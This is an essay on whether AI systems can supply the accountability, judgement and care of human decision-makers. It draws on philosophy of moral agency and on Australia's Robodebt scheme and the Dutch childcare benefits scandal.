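# Can AI systems have the accountability, judgement and care that a human decision-maker brings?

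## What changes when a person makes the decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about particular people, such as who gets a loan, how much tax someone owes or whether a family qualifies for a benefit. It is now common, and in a number of countries computers do much of the work of deciding on student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Many people object that the software makes mistakes or treats one group worse than another, which better software could fix, at least in principle. People also object that a machine cannot answer for a decision, does not weigh the particular case and does not care, and better software would not meet these objections. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what these objections amount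 to and whether putting a human in charge resolves them.

### One refusal, two deciders

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for help with her rent. The rule excludes anyone whose average income over the last three months exceeds a fixed ceiling. In one of those months her employer paid her for overtime from the year before, which lifts her average just above the ceiling. In one version, software reads her payslips, works out the average and sends a refusal. In the other, an official reads the same payslips, gets the same figure and sends the same letter. The software and the official are also assumed to have the same error rate, with four in every hundred refusals mistaken. A matched comparison pairs two decisions like these, one made by a machine and one by a person, with the same facts, outcome and accuracy. Because accuracy is the same in both, a complaint that goes away when the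 official decides must have been about something else.

She could complain that the refusal is wrong. That complaint is equally strong against the official and the software, because we have assumed that they have the same error rate.

She could say that nobody will answer for the decision, and here the official does seem to make a difference. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze considers a similar loan application and grants that a simple credit-score procedure "could be essentially the same whether a human or a computer does it". Afterwards, though, an applicant can ask a financial adviser for reasons, object if they are bad, and go to a supervisor or a regulator. She may get no reasons from a computer, and she gains nothing by blaming it. Goetze adds that greater accuracy would not remove the problem, since even the most accurate system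 will sometimes err and somebody then has to answer for the error.

She could also complain that nobody looked at her case. Whether the official's involvement fixes that depends on what he did, and so far he has only averaged three payslips. If that counts as looking at her case, then the software looked at it too. Many real officials are in his position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how automation has moved decisions away from officials who once judged, for example, whether to give a warning instead of a speeding fine. Managers and the computer experts who turn policy into code now hold that power, and the staff citizens still meet can often change very little.

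Suppose instead that the official notices the overtime payment, sees that it belongs to last year, and thinks about setting it aside, but decides against it because the office counts everyone else's money in the month it arrives. The letter is the same, but someone has now considered whether the payment should count.

Finally, she could say that nobody cared. Susienka (2026) makes this point about judges and doctors in *Bearing the Moral Weight*: "Making a life-changing determination about another person ought not leave us cold". Susienka intends this to hold even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. A human official can also be cold, so having a person decide makes care possible but doesn't guarantee it.

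Why, then, do some of the complaints seem to fade when he takes over? People run together at least three explanations.

Human decision-makers may have capacities that software lacks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues with little hedging that these capacities, including the capacity for moral responsibility, are what make human involvement valuable. Susienka makes a more specific argument, writing "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me", and supports it by claiming that probability reveals nothing about any individual case. This claim is too strong. A doctor who knows that nine in ten patients with a certain scan recover knows something useful about the patient in front of her, and an official who applies an income ceiling is also sorting people by category. Susienka's argument still supports a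 narrower demand, that someone ask whether the general pattern fits this person.

Or he may only make the procedure look better. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people increasingly use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety without justification, much as companies use "greenwashing" to look environmentally responsible. On this account, a forged signature on the letter would reassure the woman as much as a real one.

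Having a person make the decision may also hide a fault without correcting it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on research into professionals who keep formal authority over a decision while the system shapes their judgement by shifting their attention and confidence. An official who sees "refuse" on his screen before he opens the payslips may be influenced in this way. The paper criticises this research for concentrating on the professional and neglecting the person affected by the decision.

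These explanations can be told apart. If the official supplies something real, the complaint should return when an official who lacks it replaces him. If only the appearance of a human decision matters, the complaint should fade whenever the applicant believes that a person decided, whether or not one did. If the official merely hides the fault, the complaint should return when someone looks closely at how he reached the decision. Different complaints may have different explanations. The official seems to make a real difference to the complaint "Nobody will answer for it", since the applicant can question him. "Nobody looked at my case" could have any of the three explanations, depending on the office.

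Ordinary people seem to make similar distinctions. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people want from AI decisions, uses the headings explainability, negotiability and humanity, which resemble the complaints about answering, looking and caring. Its participants saw strong advantages to AI in many cases, and their approval often depended on exactly what the humans and the AI would each do at each stage. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies with nearly 4,000 participants in the UK, who tended to think worse of people who outsource tasks to AI than of people who do the work themselves, especially when the task was personal or emotionally meaningful. The studies covered tasks rather than official decisions, so the finding applies to benefit refusals only by analogy. Still, participants disapproved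 of the person who handed over the task, and the complaint that "nobody cared" expresses a similar disapproval.

### Accountability, judgement and care

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the benefits official, the forum might be a tribunal or his own manager. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into steps and calls the first, giving reasons, answerability. Debate may follow, and then consequences, good or bad. In practice, explanation and consequences can each occur without the other. A press officer can explain a refusal without facing any consequences for it, and a department can pay a fine and never tell the woman why she lost her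 rent.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call someone to account. The distinction matters for machines because an office can build such a mechanism around software that has no virtues.

Most of this happens after the decision, but responsibility can also come before it. Goetze uses John Ladd's 1989 distinction between negative responsibility, which is about finding someone to blame when things go wrong, and positive responsibility, the duties that computing professionals already have to the people who use their systems. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which is about designing systems that respond to human reasons and leave a traceable human responsible, adds that people should be aware of their responsibility when they make the decision. An official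 who first learns at the tribunal that a refusal was his responsibility is accountable for it, but he never took that responsibility on. Susienka wants someone to take responsibility in advance even when the decision is correct. She thinks somebody should endorse this judgement for this person, aware of what it will do to her life.

Judgement means seeing which considerations matter in a particular case and deciding on that basis, beyond applying a rule. Noticing that the overtime belongs to last year is a small example. Discretion is the authority to depart from a rule or recommendation when the case calls for it. An official can have one without the other, since they may notice the overtime but have no power to act on it, or have the power and never look. In Goetze's loan example, a student without a credit history might qualify for a favourable offer and can raise this with an adviser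 who forgot to mention it, whereas software with no field for student status cannot account for it. A programmer could add the field, but someone would have to think of it first, and the next applicant will have some other circumstance that nobody thought of.

Care is concern for a particular person's good that shows in attention, action and follow-up. Suppose the official refuses the application and then rings the woman to tell her that the overtime will soon drop out of her three-month average, so that she should apply again, and suppose he makes a note to check that she has. The refusal stands, and the comparison is still a matched one. (A standard letter could carry the same advice. Whether that would be care, or only a good letter, is a harder question than it looks.)

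A decision-maker can have accountability, judgement or care without having the other two. The official who averages the payslips and signs his name is accountable, but he uses very little judgement and perhaps no care. An expert panel that meets in secret and publishes no reasons may have excellent judgement but be accountable to no one. A kind clerk may worry about the woman and ring her twice, yet misread her file, in an office too disorganised for anyone to hold him accountable. So good judgement would not by itself make a machine accountable, and a well-run complaints desk does not mean that anyone looked at the file.

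### Moral agents and people in the loop

Asking someone for reasons, or blaming them, assumes that they are fit to be treated this way. Such a being is usually called a moral agent, but definitions of the term vary. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) collects some of them. Haksar defines moral agents as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, and Watson defines them as those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. Other criteria include obligation, praise and blame, autonomy and answerability, and a being might meet some of these criteria without meeting the rest. Semler settles on "a genuine source of moral action", which means roughly a being that can act from moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for what it does. A toddler can act but is not a moral agent, because it has no moral concepts yet.

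Other writers require much less for accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi and Sanders count a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent that is accountable, because people can correct or punish it, but not responsible. By Bovens's definition, the dog is not accountable, because it cannot explain itself to a forum. Some of the disagreement over whether AI can be accountable is therefore about what the word means. There is less disagreement about present machines, which most philosophers, according to the encyclopedia, would not call moral agents if that implied moral responsibility. Philosophers still disagree about what a future machine would need to qualify, and the debate is often about phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experiences.

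In the meantime, offices combine people and software, and three rough terms describe how. With a human in the loop, an official must approve each refusal before it goes out. With a human on the loop, refusals go out automatically while the official watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, software reads the payslips and sends the letter, and the woman deals with a person only if she appeals.

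Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) infers that institutions will have to involve humans, and warns that with an advanced system the human may play no meaningful part in the outcome. Wilson and colleagues distrust the loop metaphor altogether because it obscures what people actually do. They have a point, since "in the loop" describes both an official who spends an hour on a file and one who clicks "approve" every ten seconds. A comparison between software and "an official" therefore means little until someone specifies which kind of official is meant.

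### The IBM slide

The best-known statement of the intuition that decisions need an accountable person is a typed page that people usually attribute to IBM in 1979. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision".

The image's origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that it first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet by @bumblebike, who said it came from internal training in 1979. Someone had found it among their father's work papers. In 2021, @bumblebike wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. When Jonty Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives about it, the reference desk searched several times and found nothing, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The date therefore rests on a photograph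 and one person's word. In *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, Bonderud nevertheless quotes the lines and credits them to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Bonderud also asks whether AI should make management decisions, and answers "Maybe".

*Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* is a 1977 technical report by Mowshowitz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. It starts from citizens' ability to make informed judgements and elected officials' growing habit of delegating authority to professional managers.

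The slide concludes that a computer must not make decisions because it cannot be accountable. That follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it, and a manager might hand decisions to software and answer for them herself. Whether she fairly could, having neither controlled nor foreseen the particular decision, is the problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. The slide also leaves out judgement and care. A machine that people could somehow hold to account would meet the slide's objection, but the woman with the overtime could still say that nobody had looked.

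### Four positions

Some philosophers hold that machines cannot have these features at all. Purves and colleagues, cited by Susienka, argue that moral judgement requires capacities that no robot could have even in principle, such as moral imagination or experiences with a particular felt quality. Semler holds that a machine could have at least what moral agency requires, because a being can understand moral reasons and act for them without being conscious. A third view is that people owe it to one another to make certain decisions themselves, whatever machines become. Semler (2025) defends a version of this view too, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, because some decisions call for more than moral agency. A fourth view is that organisations and law can supply accountability around the machine. For example, Helen Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for software developers in the 1990s, as Goetze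 recounts.

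## How missing accountability, judgement and care cause harm

All four positions are based on the assumption that something goes wrong when accountability, judgement or care is missing. Two government scandals, one Australian and one Dutch, show what can go wrong, and official inquiries later worked out who had done what at each step. Neither scandal allows a comparison of the same system with and without staff, because Australia changed how it calculated debts at the same time as it withdrew the staff who checked them, and the Netherlands kept its staff throughout.

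### Robodebt

Robodebt, a scheme that ran in Australia between 2015 and 2019, demanded money back from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays these benefits, set them each fortnight based on what the person had earned in that fortnight. But the scheme checked old payments against yearly earnings from the tax office. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and raised a debt where the result differed from what the person had reported.

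Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no job. The real benefit rules are more complicated, but suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On A$1,000 a fortnight, she would qualify for only A$50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and to owe A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

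Suppose another woman has the same yearly earnings but claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights when she was working, and hid her wages. She owes A$6,500 under these rules because she qualified for no benefit, but averaging gives A$5,850 for her too. The calculation uses only the yearly total and the zero earnings each woman reported, which are identical, so better arithmetic could not distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one, and someone has to find out when each of them worked.

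Centrelink's officers used to treat a mismatch between tax records and reported income only as a reason to investigate, according to the inquiry's description, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, required the employer to supply pay details. In the honest woman's case, her employer's pay details would have ended the matter.

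Robodebt dropped most of these steps. The department could now raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed, according to the same part of the inquiry's report, reposted by Self-Employed Australia. It gave recipients an income figure and a period of employment, which might be wrong, and they had to produce details to contradict them. Anyone who failed to do so faced a debt and possibly a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the honest woman's bill to A$6,435. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA, the scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so she might have had to prove years later that an employer had not been paying her.

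Averaging income will turn up more discrepancies whether or not anyone was overpaid. The government nonetheless presented the change as an improvement. Butt (2017), in *Administrative law and Centrelink’s “robodebt” system*, recalls the minister's announcement that reducing officers' involvement had significantly increased the number of discrepancies found.

An official with judgement would probably have seen the problem with averaging, because it affects the most ordinary kind of welfare recipient. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. Many recipients don't work standard full-time hours, and students' earnings follow an academic year that doesn't match the tax year. An officer who had spent a month on such files would know this. The department asked Deanna Amato's employer for information only after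 she had challenged her debt in the Federal Court, according to the court submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders that her averaged debt was unlawful.

The senior people who chose this unlawful formula were at fault, not the software, which divided by 26 correctly. Government lawyers had advised before the launch that the method did not comply with the legislation, but their department left the advice in draft. The Australian National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* adds that Mark Withnell, a general manager, intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. All these people were capable of the judgement that software lacks, but either they did not use it or others kept their conclusions from the ministers who approved the scheme.

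Some recipients objected and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. Each win cancelled one person's debt but did not change the formula. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that the agency tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them, which suggests that neither happened reliably before.

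Other checks on the scheme failed too. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, looked into it in 2017, and the NACC found that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary, intentionally misled that investigation. Colleen Taylor, an employee in the department, noticed what was wrong and tried to raise concerns the same year, but she had no power to stop it. The Royal Commission's recommendations include better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it.

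Care was missing when the money was collected. Centrelink could mark a file to show that a recipient was vulnerable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted to end any feature that let these markers expire automatically, and wanted staff to speak to the person before removing one. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. Others took out loans or used up their retirement savings. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. An official who cared what happened to de Somerville would have called her before taking the money, and the conversation might have revealed how weak the evidence for the debt was.

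Counts of the people affected vary. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number caught up in the scheme at more than 440,000. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to claw back A$1.7 billion, but it led to about A$2.4 billion in redress. Most of that, A$1.76 billion, is debts that the government cancelled or refunded. The total also includes A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in September 2025, after victims used evidence from the inquiry to reopen an earlier settlement. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* notes that the agreement still needed the court's approval.

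The state has paid, but individuals have faced much lighter consequences. An earlier disciplinary process led to fines and demotions but no dismissals. The anti-corruption commission published its findings on 11 March (NACC, 2026). It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the former prime minister who had launched the scheme as a minister. The commission referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions from its own investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. It also heard its witnesses in private (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*), so the people who had received the debt notices never heard the officials questioned there.

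### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch scandal, officials were present and the harm happened anyway, which suggests that Australia needed to do more than put the officers back. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that Robodebt was not technically AI, but he took the inquiry's key message to be that "There should have been a human in the loop".

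By an early estimate, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. It ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The state paid this benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the childcare bill themselves.

From 2013 the authority's benefits department used a risk-classification model to select applications for review. The model scored applications according to how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's investigation of the model found that they received no explanation of why a score was high. An official who knows that a file has been flagged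 but not why can easily mistake an ordinary gap in the paperwork for fraud.

The officials' next step depended on a rule about recovering benefits. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €8,000 and the mother must pay €2,000, but she can prove only €1,900 of her share. In such a case, the department treated the mother as having no right to any benefit for that year and reclaimed all €8,000, eighty times the missing €100. It could reasonably have based the benefit on the €9,900 for which there was proof, which at 80 per cent gives €7,920, and asked for €80 back.

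For years the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted that the law required this. In October 2019 it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate recovery. On this later reading, officials had had some discretion all along, but using it before the ruling would have meant going against the court's earlier decisions. An official could therefore have understood that the €8,000 demand was absurd and still have sent it.

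Officials also caused harm that did not depend on a risk score. In 2014 a team in the department stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because it suspected fraud at the childminding agency they used. It cut off each family before anyone had shown that the family had done something wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised this as disproportionately harsh in 2017. An official with judgement would have asked what each family had done. Susienka demands the same of algorithms when she asks for a judgement about her own case, and these human officials failed to meet that demand.

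There was also little room for care. Parents who the authority decided had acted with intent or gross negligence could not get the usual affordable payment plan. As a result, the parents with the largest debts often had the least help paying them.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, objected in a memo that the department had treated the families in the agency case wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers set the advice aside. Palmen had the judgement, and she seems to have cared as well, but the decision was not hers. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the scandal, criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority and ministers. The model was faulty, but the fault only affected whose files officials opened. The demands were ruinously large because of how the department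 and the courts interpreted the law.

Some of that law is still in force. According to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026), someone who slightly exceeds the wealth limit can still lose a whole benefit, and the benefits system produced 576,000 high recoveries in 2024. The department suspended its intensive checks in 2020 because of the scandal and did not start reintroducing them in stages until 2025, so the old style of enforcement cannot explain all of these recoveries.

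The Dutch state harmed these parents by failing to look at their individual cases, and its effort to compensate them has shown how long individual judgement takes. About 69,000 people applied for redress and the state has recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a statement on the Dutch government's website. Parents who had lost more, such as a home or a job, could ask a committee to assess their actual losses. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) explains that some 9,000 were waiting for this assessment when the government calculated that clearing the queue would take another 15 years and asked them to choose a faster route based on standard amounts.

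Parents now have two routes to compensation, and both use the same framework to calculate it. One is a digital portal, which can produce an offer within a month. In the other, a foundation listens to the parent's story and then assesses the damage, which takes about three months. Four in five parents choose the foundation, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. This is weak evidence that people will wait longer to have someone listen to them, because these parents have good reason to distrust a government portal and might have chosen a slow portal run by a charity just as often.

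Courts have struggled to speed up decisions on parents' actual losses. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these decisions had stalled completely and that financial penalties were not helping, so it stopped imposing them. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court refused to follow the Council, because without a penalty parents could not make the authority obey a judgment. The state's liability may also be growing. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), says that a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, in a judgment published on 25 November 2026.

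### How the damage spreads

Taylor in Australia and Palmen in the Netherlands both noticed that the results were absurd, but for years it made no difference. Employing people who can notice such problems is therefore not enough. They also need to see the individual file, understand what the figures mean for the person, and be able to stop the letter or reach someone who can. Robodebt removed officers from most files, while Dutch officers still handled files but had to work with an unexplained score and a rule they believed they could not bend.

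An objection can fail in a similar way even when a tribunal upholds it. The tribunal decides only that recipient's case, and the people responsible for the formula may never have to defend it. This matters more with software than it did with human officers. An officer who loses an appeal may handle the next file differently, but a program will repeat the calculation until someone changes it, so the objection has to reach a person who can.

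A person's hardship matters morally, and it can also be a sign that someone has made a mistake. If a woman on benefits is distressed and says she cannot possibly owe A$5,850, she may be wrong, but her distress is a reason to check her file again. An official who cares about it will sometimes find a mistake that an indifferent one would miss. Automatic collection removes this check as well as the kindness, so even someone who thinks only accuracy matters has a reason to want care.

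An AI system can also concentrate its mistakes on one group of people and repeat them, even if it is wrong no more often than human officials. If a hundred officials each get four per cent of their cases wrong, their mistakes are likely to occur in different kinds of cases, because one misreads payslips and another is too strict about rent. An unlucky applicant who tries again may get a better official. A program that gets four per cent of the same cases wrong may make all its mistakes on people with one thing in common, such as seasonal work, and those people will get the same wrong answer each time they apply. There are similar worries about Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud and about nH Predict, which American health insurers used to forecast how long patients would need care, and which has led to litigation.

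One advantage of repetition is that people can correct a shared error all at once, which they could not do for a hundred officials' scattered misreadings. When Australia gave up on averaging in 2020, it could identify 470,000 debts with the same defect and promise to repay them in full.

### The same harms without software

Public offices managed to be unaccountable, careless and cold long before they had computers, and the Australian agency itself provides a striking example. Income apportionment was a practice of spreading the pay on one payslip across the neighbouring benefit fortnights that it overlapped. An agency document released under freedom-of-information law admits that unlawful apportionment went back to 1991 and gives a best estimate of at least 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025). The outlet is openly partisan, but the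 figures it quotes are the agency's own. They are several times larger than Robodebt's. (The typical error was probably much smaller, since moving some pay into the next fortnight distorts a claim less than spreading half a year's wages over the whole year.)

The legal question was which fortnight a payment counts in, and it was still before the Federal Court of Australia (2025) more than thirty years after the practice began. The same question decided the rent application of the woman with last year's overtime. An officer who follows a wrong instruction in every file repeats the error at scale, just as a program does, and officers worked on the files for decades without exposing it.

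Indifference can also arise without software. The Royal Commission identified politicians as a source of hostile attitudes to welfare recipients and said they should abandon "the narrative of taxpayer versus welfare recipient", as quoted in a summary released by the foreign ministry, DFAT. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how such an unreliable method got into government, but she writes in the preface, reposted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme failed the public interest.

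These examples show that automation didn't create the problem, but it can make it worse. Before Robodebt, Centrelink's matching program found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated about 20,000 of them because they had no time for the rest. Under Robodebt, the government expected to send 20,000 notices a week. The limit on officers' time had been protecting most people from a false debt, though nobody had designed it to do so.

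## The view that machines cannot have these features

Most of the officials in the Australian and Dutch scandals could have judged the cases in front of them and cared about the people involved, but they failed to. Some philosophers think that software lacks these abilities altogether. If they are right, training a better model will not answer the complaints of the woman with the overtime. These philosophers disagree about what machines lack and which machines their arguments cover. Some arguments apply only to machines without minds or feelings, while at least one seems to rule out anything that people could build.

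### Decisions that belong to someone

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) starts from what ethics is like, whereas most writing on whether AI can be ethical starts from what machines can do. It draws heavily on the work of the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita.

He imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, although in private he has often put his family first. He left no instructions, so Adam, an only child, has to decide. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam loves his father and can't make up his mind. A friend tells him about an app that very accurately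 reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts. Adam types in the details, does what the app suggests and sleeps well.

In two other cases, people rely on advice for practical decisions. Brian struggles with compound interest and uses an app to plan his mortgage. Charles takes his car to a garage that a friend recommends and does what the engineer advises. Neither man thinks hard about the decision, and neither does anything wrong. They would be foolish to ignore the advice, and if it turns out to be mistaken, they can truthfully tell themselves that they acted sensibly on what they knew. Adam cannot console himself in this way if he comes to believe that he chose wrongly. He will regret his own decision, however good the app was.

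Sparrow explains the difference by saying that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, whereas a moral decision belongs to the person who has to make it, even after they have taken advice. Ethics is still not just opinion, since Adam cannot make his choice right by approving of it. But part of getting it right is thinking about it well. Tiredness might cause Brian to get the sum wrong, but his mistake would be the wrong figure, not the tiredness. If Adam thinks about his father in a shallow or sentimental way, then on Gaita's view the shallowness is itself a way of being wrong.

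The example may be persuasive partly because Zack is Adam's father. Suppose instead that a hospital manager follows a published protocol to decide which of two patients she has never met gets the last intensive-care bed. That seems much less shallow, and many people would be alarmed if she consulted her feelings. The official with the payslips is more like the manager than like Adam. Sparrow could accept all this, because the manager still has to answer for following the protocol. A single benefits file can also contain both sorts of problem, since averaging three months' income is a sum like Brian's but deciding whether last year's overtime should count is not.

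The same view explains why it matters who gives moral advice. A correct answer to a sum is just as good from someone who has never been right before, but Adam would do best to listen to someone who has faced a similar choice. Such a person can "stand behind" their words, as Gaita puts it. They speak seriously, accept that others may hold them to what they say, and have led a life that gives their words weight. Sparrow remarks that the same sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face or voice by which we could tell wisdom from glibness, so at most it can advise Adam as a book can.

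He also argues from remorse that a machine could not itself be moral. A decision is a moral decision for someone only if it makes sense to imagine them feeling remorse about it. We can talk sensibly of remorse only where we can tell real remorse from pretence, which we do by seeing people's faces, hearing their voices and living alongside them. Machines have no such faces, voices or lives, so it makes no sense to attribute remorse to them, and nothing they decide is a moral decision for them. For the attribution to make sense, guilt would have to be able to blight a machine's life, and forgiveness to transform it. Chatbots already apologise fluently, but on this view even a more moving apology would not show us whether the remorse was real.

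Sparrow says machines will lack what is needed "for the foreseeable future", but he admits he struggles to imagine one ever having it. He suspects that if a machine had an expressive body and a place in our daily lives, and we came to see remorse in it, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. His argument therefore applies to any possible machine, but partly by definition.

The emphasis on faces is also open to question. A woman who can move only her eyes after a stroke has almost no facial expression, yet nobody doubts that she could feel remorse. Sparrow might answer that we know her as a human being with a past. But then her history matters more than her face, and it is less obvious that a machine could never have a history with us.

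### Hal, and people without remorse

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees that ethics is more than a fixed set of rules, but changes the example. In the new version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices, including how he will feel about moral questions. Adam cannot decide about his father and time is running out. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems flippant. Nobody knew his father better than Adam did, so he turns to whoever knows Adam best, which is Hal. He takes its advice, knowing that he will have to live with the decision whoever advised him. Gogoshin doubts that we would criticise this Adam, and that seems right, because he has taken the matter seriously and doesn't pretend that someone else decided.

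It is less clear that Hal has given Adam moral advice. Hal can tell Adam what someone with his values would probably choose, but Adam wanted to know what he ought to choose. If Adam has always been a little selfish about his father, an accurate prediction will reflect that. Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own by which to judge Adam's.

The reply about the tea towel is better. Someone might read a message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, and still decide to live by it. If so, good moral advice does not always depend on the adviser having lived a life. Sparrow already allows that information from a book can help frame a decision, so he and Gogoshin disagree mainly about how much such advice can help a person in Adam's position.

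Gogoshin also thinks that a machine might be a moral agent. People often know what they ought to do but fail to do it because they are weak-willed, impulsive, selfish or inattentive, and a machine that worked out the right answer might act on it more reliably. Remorse may just be part of how human beings notice what matters morally and come to act on it, and a machine might do so in some other way. Gogoshin is only cautiously optimistic about this.

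The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that a military robot that sometimes errs needs "machine guilt", an internal state that prompts it to revise its picture of the world so that it does not repeat the mistake. This would do part of what remorse does for people, who often behave better after feeling it. Centrelink's averaging program would have been far less harmful if it had worked this way. But a spam filter also adjusts itself when someone marks a message as wanted, and nobody thinks it regrets anything. This kind of adjustment therefore leaves open Sparrow's question of whether having done wrong could matter to the machine.

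We still blame people who feel no remorse. This is less of a problem for Sparrow than it first appears, because he requires only that we can make sense of their feeling it. We understand what it would mean for a callous fraudster to feel remorse. His victims may wait years for it, and we learn something about him from its absence, as we would not with a photocopier.

### The lawful soldier

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. This objection would apply even if the machine's decisions were as good as a person's, so it bears directly on the matched comparison.

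One argument starts from the premise that anyone who decides a matter of life and death ought to act for the right reasons. To act for a reason, a being must take something as a reason. Some philosophers explain this as having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an act, and others as finding that certain considerations seem important when one thinks about it. According to this argument, software has no such attitudes, so even when it does the right thing, it does not do it for the right reasons.

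Two imagined cases support the premise about right reasons. In the first, a racist soldier obeys the laws of war but kills out of hatred. In the second, a sociopath takes no pleasure in hurting people but never sees the harm an act would do as a reason against it. He joins the army, perhaps because he likes following orders, and his country is fighting a just war. He attacks only combatants, uses no more force than the objective requires, and is very good at his job. According to the argument, anyone who is troubled by sending him to war should also be troubled by sending a machine. Armies will always recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but a policy of deploying large numbers of them would be much worse.

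Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, thinks the argument is unsound and reads it as concluding that using such weapons is impermissible. But Purves and colleagues claim only that there is always a strong reason against using these weapons to make life-and-death decisions. They think this reason could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

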